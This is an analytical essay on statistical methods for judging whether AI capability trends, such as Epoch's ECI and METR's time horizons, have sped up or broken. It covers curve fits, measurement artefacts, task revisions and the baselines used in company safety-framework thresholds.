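| Months since the change | Standard error, points a year | Date known in advance | Date chosen from the data |
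|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 45% | 20% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 97% | 85% |
| 6 | 2.8 | over 99% | 98% |

Searching for the date of a break delays detection by about a month. The usual practice of ignoring the ends of the series can delay it longer. After three years of steady progress, a new break takes more than six months to enter the middle 70% of the window, and four months to enter the middle 80%, the range Epoch searched. Until then, the search cannot place a breakpoint at the right date, however large the change is.

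Someone who needs to detect a break sooner can test the most recent months separately, with a threshold simulated for that purpose. But running a 5% test after every new record will eventually produce a false alarm, so the threshold has to allow for all the planned checks as well as all the candidate break dates.

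## Choosing between a break and a smooth curve

A test that rejects a single straight line shows that the rate of progress changed, but not that it changed on a particular date. Break tests compare a straight line with a bent one, and the bent line fits better even when the rate just rises a little every month.

### How well a bent line imitates a curve

Suppose a long, evenly spaced series follows a quadratic curve exactly, so its rate rises by the same amount every year. A bent line with its breakpoint in the middle removes 15/16 of the squared error left by a straight line, so the F statistic for a break will be very large even though there is no break. Conversely, if the real trend is a bent line with its breakpoint in the middle, a quadratic removes the same share of the straight line's squared error.

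Epoch AI's bent line for the ECI rises 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. If the rate had instead climbed steadily from about 5 points a year to about 19 over the same four years, fitting a bent line to the scores would give nearly the same result. The bent line and the smooth curve differ by about half a point for a typical model. If scores scatter by 1.2 points around the trend, as they have recently, it would take roughly 40 record-setting models to tell the two apart reliably, and Epoch had 17.

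Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence for a break. Ho and colleagues noted that METR's possible change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is a speed-up of 1.75 times, close to the 1.95 they found on the ECI. But if both measures had steepened gradually, bent lines fitted to them would agree just as well.

Over the following year, the bent line implies a gain of 15.5 points and the steadily rising rate implies about 21. The best ECI score was 154 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) and 174 a year later (Claude Fable 5.2), a gain of 20. That seems to favour the smooth curve, but this evidence depends on one model. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 166, was only 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score.

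### One series, six fits

On METR's first task set, for example, the longest time horizon on record was 5.4 minutes at the end of June 2023. At the ends of the next five half-years, it was 8.5, 18.7, 41.1, 94 and 289 minutes. The fits below use the logarithms of these six values. The hyperbola is the curve y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀.

| Curve | Typical error, 2023–2025 | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
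|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 18% | 19 hours |
| Bend in March 2024 | 8% | 27 hours |
| Bend in October 2024 | 8% | 32 hours |
| Bend in April 2025 | 8% | 46 hours |
| Quadratic | 5% | 56 hours |
| Hyperbola, infinite in April 2031 | 5% | 88 hours |

The straight line is clearly the worst fit. The other five fit about equally well, since METR's confidence interval for a single model often spans a factor of two or more. But those five fits give forecasts for one year later that differ by a factor of more than three. Even among the bent lines, three different breakpoints, spread over 13 months, fit almost equally well.

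### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

One way to choose between curves is to fit them to early data and see which best predicts later data. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI did this for four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on the revised tasks
- a mathematics index, built from models' answers to individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
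- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

Epoch built the last two with the same kind of formula as the ECI. For WeirdML, it first corrected the scores for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible. If guessing earns 20% and the highest possible score is 90%, a raw score of 55% counts as 50%.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure:

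| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one rate for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | constant, or changes once; the BIC decides |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
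| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

None of the eight levels off, so the study could find steady progress or a speed-up, but not an approaching ceiling.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third assigned each day the best score so far, and the fourth filled in the days between records with straight lines.

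The fourth version corrects a bias in the third. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and records come six months apart, the best score so far is on average 3.5 points below a line joining the records. If records come two months apart, the gap is 1.2 points. This change in release frequency would therefore add 2.3 points of apparent progress even if the pace stayed the same.

#### The prediction test

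Epoch tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured the prediction errors at several intervals and chose six months ahead as the main one before running the comparison.

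The same procedure works on the six-value series above. Here it compares a straight line with a quadratic:

| Data used | Date predicted | Straight line | Quadratic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | June 2025 | 76 minutes | 116 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Up to June 2025 | December 2025 | 179 minutes | 261 minutes | 289 minutes |

The line's first prediction is too low by about as much as the quadratic's is too high. The quadratic's second prediction is much closer than the line's, so its average error is smaller.

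To test how robust such a ranking is, Epoch removed one observation at a time and checked whether another curve ranked first. For the daily data, it removed blocks covering 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the "best-performing" set. In the small example, removing the December 2025 value leaves only the first prediction, where the straight line is slightly more accurate. One trial in six therefore reverses the ranking, so both curves belong in the set. With 20 or fewer observations, a single reversal is enough to add a curve to the set.

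Epoch calls this check approximate, and it misses some sources of uncertainty. Six-month predictions from neighbouring windows overlap, so one surprising model affects several of them. Only two to four non-overlapping six-month periods, depending on the measure, fit between the first window and the study's publication.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Its coefficients come from early data, but Epoch chose to separate reasoning models from the rest in 2026, after they had proved important. Someone forecasting in summer 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. General curves, such as the quadratic, do not have this advantage.

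#### What Epoch found

Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted best across these three measures, but several steepening curves came close on each. Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. These findings held for all four ways of preparing the data. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The study is therefore good evidence of a speed-up but weaker evidence of a break. The release of the first reasoning models is a reason to expect a break in late 2024, but the scores alone would also fit a gradual rise.

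Epoch's first explanation for the WeirdML result is that recent training has not focused on tasks with few attempts and no tools. This is plausible, but Epoch proposed it after seeing the result. Running the same problems with more attempts and tools would test it directly.

The second explanation is that WeirdML covers only a short period before reasoning models. If its scores scatter as much as the ECI's and new records come equally often, the estimated change in its slope has about twice the standard error of the ECI's. Prediction tests also favour simple curves when data are scarce, because each extra parameter adds noise to the forecast. The straight line could therefore win on WeirdML even if progress had sped up moderately.

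Epoch also warned that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. WeirdML is not evidence for this, since a computer can check answers to its tasks too.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but models could still be improving at it quickly. Measuring how quickly would take scores from several generations of models on the same tasks.

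### Superexponential forecasts

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that time horizons must eventually grow this way. If an AI system will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon has to reach infinity at some finite date. One reader, a physicist, objected that such curves are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right choice. The group's argument doesn't establish when the steepening starts, so a horizon could grow exponentially for years before turning sharply upwards.

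Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) describes a mechanism that could already be making time horizons grow superexponentially. When an AI can test its own code, it can find its mistakes and keep trying, so a long task is not much more likely to fail than a short one. The essay argues that horizons at a 50% success rate are already well into superexponential growth on tasks that are easy to verify.

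METR's data cannot settle the matter. An analysis titled *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results on individual tasks, and all four fitted about equally well. They gave very different average dates for two milestones:

| Growth of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
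| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (an S-curve) | almost never | almost never |

The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting the data hardly changed the range of plausible dates assumed at the start, so any date that such a fit produces comes mostly from the forecaster's assumptions.

Forecasts of very fast growth were too high in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. One reader, in a discussion started by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the superexponential line from *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of the year. A METR researcher, commenting on the analysis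 of METR's data, put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 42 minutes, so the line was almost six times too high.

The evidence from 2026 was mixed. Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend in February. Partly because of that model, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the analysis of METR's data estimated a constant doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, a trend starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would reach about 37 hours by November 2026, while Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder, but it doesn't support a curve steeper than an exponential.

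*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own staff's real work. The reported horizons were more than 100 times shorter than the scenario implies. METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between test tasks and real work, and the scenario's steeper curve accounts for only a factor of about three.

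The AI Futures Project has since relied less on the shape of the horizon curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called disagreement about that shape a huge weakness of their method because it leads to vastly different predictions. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers.

In November, evidence of that second kind suggested that progress was faster than they had forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. So their scenario's line for time horizons had been too high in 2025, while their model of AI-driven research was too cautious in 2026. The evidence for the 1.7 estimate is hard to check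 from outside because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### S-curves

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises exponentially at first, passes a turning point and levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts as technically true the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Its example is an epidemic, in which cases grow exponentially until most people have been infected. But knowing that a curve will level off is not enough to date its turning point. The size of the population gives a rough ceiling for an epidemic, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

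Early data don't reveal the ceiling either. An S-curve for the horizon is

h = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where γ is the ceiling and t₀ is the turning point. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly γ × e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point later by one doubling time leaves that expression unchanged, so the early data fit both versions equally well.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and placed its inflection point at 6 June 2025. An earlier S-curve fit by Kwa and colleagues had placed it far in the future.

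Much of Ge and colleagues' result comes from how they measured errors. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) counts about 40 times as much as a 50% error on GPT-4 (5.4 minutes), so the fit depends almost entirely on the models from late 2024 onwards, which happened to lie close to a straight line in minutes. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the exponential was not fitted to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and describe their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

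Measured horizons had already exceeded the curve's ceiling when the paper came out. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which for this curve is June 2025. The record horizon then was about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of a little over 200. METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks in December 2025, two months before the paper came out. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the confidence interval that Cotra reports, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

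Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The base curve turned in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to turn in June 2026. Progress can look exponential for a while because a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. The paper also proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves stops growing after the last one turns. Progress would then depend on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and according to the paper, judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field.

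This model's forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential, which doubles roughly every 200 days, until about July 2026 and then flattens. The exponential had reached only about five or six hours by then, but METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already twice that in February. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is even further above the forecast, which flattens from the summer onward.

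A supporter could fit another pair of S-curves to the newer data and find later turning points. The new fit would be no better than the first at predicting a plateau, because a ceiling shows up in the data only once growth slows on a logarithmic scale. METR's November figures, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, show no such slowdown.

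## Breaks produced by the measuring scale

Break tests and curve comparisons take the scores as given, but a trend line can bend even while AI improves at a constant pace. The scoring scale may be uneven, the testers may have replaced some of the tasks, or the test may have become too easy for the best models.

### An uneven stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. This is about right on average. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of each METR task based on which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with the logarithm of the human time. A straight line fitted well (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times the human time.

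A good average fit can hide a bad stretch, because METR's tasks run from about a second to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight line. Their simpler version uses the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β × f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, a is the AI's ability, t is the human time and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's formula f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated one curve for all 26 AIs together. The curve came out nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI, then, a half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less extra ability than going from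 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, they estimated it on four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted the results on the rest. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

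To see how such a scale affects a trend line, suppose that ability rises by a steady two units a year. The horizon doubles with each unit of ability gained outside the flat stretch and with each fifth of a unit inside it, a fraction invented for illustration.

| Tenfold rise in the horizon | Ability needed | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds to 2 minutes | 3.3 units | 20 months |
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.7 units | 4 months |
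| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 units | 20 months |

A chart of these horizons would turn sharply upwards when the best model passed two minutes and flatten again when it passed half an hour. Someone who fitted a bent line to data ending at half an hour would report a large acceleration, and one who looked again two years later would report that progress had stalled.

### Whether the flat stretch explains the 2024 break

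The estimated breaks in METR's trend fall in the spring or autumn of 2024, when the best models were inside this range. On METR's first task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29.6 minutes in October 2024. The flat stretch is therefore an obvious possible cause of the breaks.

The timing doesn't fit, however. GPT-4 was already inside the range a year before the earlier of the two break dates, so the easy doublings should have sped up the trend from 2023 until the end of 2024. Instead, METR's horizons doubled about every 240 days between GPT-4 and the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about every 120 days between that model and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes in November 2025. If the horizons are literally human working times, progress was slower through the easy doublings than through the hard ones, and correcting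 for the uneven scale would make the acceleration larger.

There may be nothing to correct, though. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each AI's ability and compared them with METR's published horizons. The two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR fits each AI's curve to its results on every task, from the shortest to the longest, so a flat stretch in the middle has little influence on the curve. METR's plot may therefore show ability on its tasks, in units that only look like human time. In that case, the bend in the published line reflects a change in how fast ability grew.

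The same work offers a check that does not depend on f, which is to plot each AI's log-odds of success at a fixed task length, such as one hour, against its release date. If ability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line for every task length. A bend that appears in the horizons but not in these lines comes from the scale.

A new flat stretch could also appear among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue beyond 30 hours, and Cotra suggests why it might not. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people nearly always split a project of several months into pieces. If most year-long software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, an AI that can handle the pieces is close to handling the whole, and difficulty would stop rising with length. The horizon would then rise sharply even if ability kept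 growing at the same rate. Cotra thinks splitting projects up will probably not work completely, since planning the pieces is itself a long task, but expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

### What happens when the tasks change

METR has revised its tasks twice since the first set of 170. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording, the human time or both for another 53. That left 228 tasks, and the number estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 models. These seven have scores on both sets:

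| Model | First task set | Revised set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Revising the task set lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the doubling time was 188 days on the first set and 148 days on the revised one, although the models had not changed.

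METR changed its testing software at the same time and checked how much that mattered. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same with the old and new software. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the shifts, and that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

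The new doubling times are within the old confidence intervals, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance because the intervals measure how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets share 155 tasks. A difference that is small relative to those intervals can still be larger than chance would produce between two overlapping sets.

The joined series keeps first-set scores for the three models from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), which METR could not easily retest. It has the same slope as the old series but fits a straight line slightly less well. The join also leaves a step in the data where the task sets change, because GPT-4's score fell 35% on the revised tasks, equal to about four months of progress at the long-run rate. Nobody knows whether the revised tasks would have lowered the earlier models' scores too, so a break dated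 to early 2023 in the joined series may come from the change of tasks.

The second revision, Time Horizon 2, came in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Combining scores from the old and new task sets into one series could show a false slowdown. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours in February on the earlier tasks, and the best public model scored up to 27 hours on the new ones, an increase of only 1.2 doublings. If that model came out between September and mid-November, the combined series gives a doubling time of six to eight months, whereas Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months on the new tasks. The only safe way to join two task sets is to test several models, ideally both old and new, on both sets and see whether their scores shift by the same factor.

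### When the test runs out of long tasks

The first task set had few tasks of the lengths that the best models were about to reach. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took a person between one and four hours, and only six of those took more than two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and in none at tasks of two to four hours. Its fitted horizon was just under an hour because the curve had to fall steeply to approach that zero. Solving two or three more tasks would have changed the horizon a lot. During 2025 the best horizon on this set rose from under one hour to almost five, so the trend for that year depended on a small number of tasks.

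The 2026 models had the same problem at longer task lengths. METR's *February 2026 progress report* noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The revised set lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end was more than five times the estimate. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the set. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, so few tasks remained that could distinguish it from a stronger model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

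Scores on a benchmark with a maximum flatten as models approach it. Time horizons have no maximum, but they become erratic as models approach the longest tasks in the set, because there are few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its actual one. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

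A few tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the shape of the curve does. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% shorter, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR thinks the model is simply very good at optimisation problems, but another reasonable selection of tasks would have contained fewer such problems.

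The human times are the other weak point. METR's contractors timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest have estimated times. In METR's analysis, 80% of single human attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Noise of this size widens the intervals and also biases the longest times upward, since tasks end up at the top of the list partly because someone overestimated them. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than listed, which makes the horizons of the models that solve them too long.

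METR tried to measure this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Because the correction mostly affects the newest models, it would also flatten the fitted line. The correction is very uncertain, though, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

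In an earlier note, METR reported its researcher Tom Cunningham's warning that systematic errors in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. On the revised tasks, the frontier time horizon rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 minutes in November, doubling every 113 days. If inflated task lengths had made Opus 4.5's horizon 1.5 times too long, the true doubling time would be 149 days.

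### Errors that leave the slope alone

Many complaints about METR's human times concern errors that affect all tasks equally. METR acknowledges, for example, that engineers at leading AI labs would be faster than its contractors, and that using the arithmetic mean of several people's times would raise the averages by about 25%. These errors multiply every horizon by the same factor, so they can't bend the trend line, but they change the date at which it reaches a given horizon, such as a month.

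In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by almost five months. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

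The slope would change if stronger people were timed on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and recent models' horizons would be too short. If the people timed on 16-hour tasks are twice as fast as those timed on one-minute tasks, and the gap grows evenly in between, then the range from one minute to 16 hours covers about 11 true doublings instead of 10. A measured doubling time of 197 days should then be about 179 days.

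An error that grows this evenly changes the rate without bending the line. The change is small because the error is spread over so many doublings, which is why METR trusts the long-run trend even if its timing errors depend on task length. The line bends if the error begins only at a certain length, for instance if METR needed specialists only for tasks over eight hours. It would then look too flat from the date frontier models reached those tasks. Overestimated task lengths have the opposite effect, and it is hard to know which error is larger without the data.

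### One artefact behind two measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up in 2024, with a best-fitting break in April of that year. People often treat it and METR's trend as confirming each other, but that confirmation is much weaker if the same artefact bends both.

Both measures convert success rates into ability with the same S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts for about as much as a rise from 95% to 98%. If real tests follow a different curve, both scales are stretched or squeezed in the same way, although this probably affects the details more than the overall trend.

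A bigger concern is that people design tests around current models. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, and other benchmark designers have similar reasons to aim just above the frontier. If new benchmarks after 2023 each covered a narrower range of ability than the old ones, a steady gain in ability would make scores rise faster. Epoch's method corrects for this by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark, but the correction depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shape.

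Training could also cause a break in both trends, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade. If this kind of training grew quickly during 2024, scores on gradable tests would have risen faster than ability at other work, and the ECI and METR's measure would have sped up at about the same time.

The best reply to the argument about test design is that METR's tasks do not change between revisions. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks in the revised set, so new benchmarks could create a break in the ECI but not in METR's trend. If both speed-ups were artefacts, two unrelated causes would have to produce them in the same year, which is possible but less likely than a single artefact.

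This reply does not answer the training argument, because developers can train for the skills that a fixed set of tasks measures. Evidence from other kinds of work would help more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on other tests, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A critic writing on the AI news site Transformer replied that these tests share the faults of METR's own, since annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading labs train hard for all of them. METR says that the data for many of these tests are less robust than its own.

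The critic is right that these tests are not independent measurements, and the domain study looked for exponential growth in general, which is easier to establish than a break in 2024. Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is decent evidence that AI has improved faster at gradable tasks since 2024, but it is little better than either measure alone as evidence about AI's abilities in general.

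## What "twice as fast" is measured against

A slope ratio divides a recent rate of progress by an earlier one, the baseline. The baseline affects the ratio as much as the recent rate does, though arguments about acceleration tend to concern the recent rate. Lowering the baseline by a fifth raises the ratio by a quarter. The choice of baseline became a practical matter in 2026 because Anthropic's safety rules have a threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the company's own measurements are close to it.

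### Baselines in company safety rules

Several AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that ties precautions to what their models can do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", with two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
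- The speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used different baselines in the frameworks they published in 2025:

| Framework | Baseline | Speed-up that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2 times |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Progress in 2024 | 5 times, for several months |
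| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Historical rates | "Substantially" faster |

The fivefold speed-up is one of two ways to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. A lower threshold, which also refers to 2024, applies when AI helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have helped them that year.

OpenAI's baseline is the easiest to apply because it covers a fixed period, 2024, but analysts could still disagree about it because progress that year was uneven. OpenAI's scores jumped when the first reasoning models arrived that September, and an analyst who counts the jump gets a much higher baseline than one who stops in August. Google DeepMind's wording specifies neither the period nor the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's wording requires analysts to judge when AI began to contribute much and how long a rate has to last to be "sustained".

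A limit on the level of capability, unlike a limit on the rate of progress, needs no baseline period. Kaplan describes such a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each lab would set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve in response, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay under the limit while its finished models improved quickly.

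### How the baseline moves the ratio across 2

Suppose a lab's index score rises by 11 points in 2023, 15 in 2024, 10 in 2025 and 26 in 2026, and AI began to contribute much to the research only in 2026. The ratio for 2026 depends on which earlier years the analyst uses:

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The previous year, 2025 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Average of 2023 to 2025 | 12 | 2.2 |
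| Fastest two years in a row, 2023 and 2024 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Fastest single year, 2024 | 15 | 1.7 |

Either of the last two rows could be the "fastest sustained rate". The lab has just reached the threshold if a rate has to last two years to count as sustained, but is well short of it if one year is enough.

Using the fastest of several earlier periods as the baseline also biases the ratio downward. Suppose the true rate was 12 points a year for three years, and each yearly estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the three estimates will be 13.7 on average, so a true doubling to 24 points a year would typically appear as a ratio of 1.75. The bias is smaller for longer periods, which have smaller errors. Averaging over the whole earlier period avoids the bias, but any slow stretches in that period make the ratio larger.

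The measured speedup in Anthropic's public ECI scores depends just as much on the baseline. Anthropic's recent rate of at least 23 points a year is 1.8 times its rate from July 2023 to September 2025, but 2.6 times its rate over the last seven months of that period, when its progress was unusually slow. The recent rate is only 1.6 times OpenAI's rate after September 2024.

The date when AI began to contribute is also debatable. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. On that evidence, a baseline from before AI contributed should end around the start of 2025. That would exclude Anthropic's slow months in 2025, but also its large gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February.

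### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

The most detailed outside estimate of a company's acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the review from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

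METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. The choice of date can affect the slope. If a lab starts holding its models back three months longer than before, a year's progress appears to take 15 months by release date, and the recent rate looks a fifth lower than it is.

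METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimates a slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace.

#### What the interval leaves out

The interval includes 2, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether the pace has doubled. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the ratio is above 2 is about 40%.

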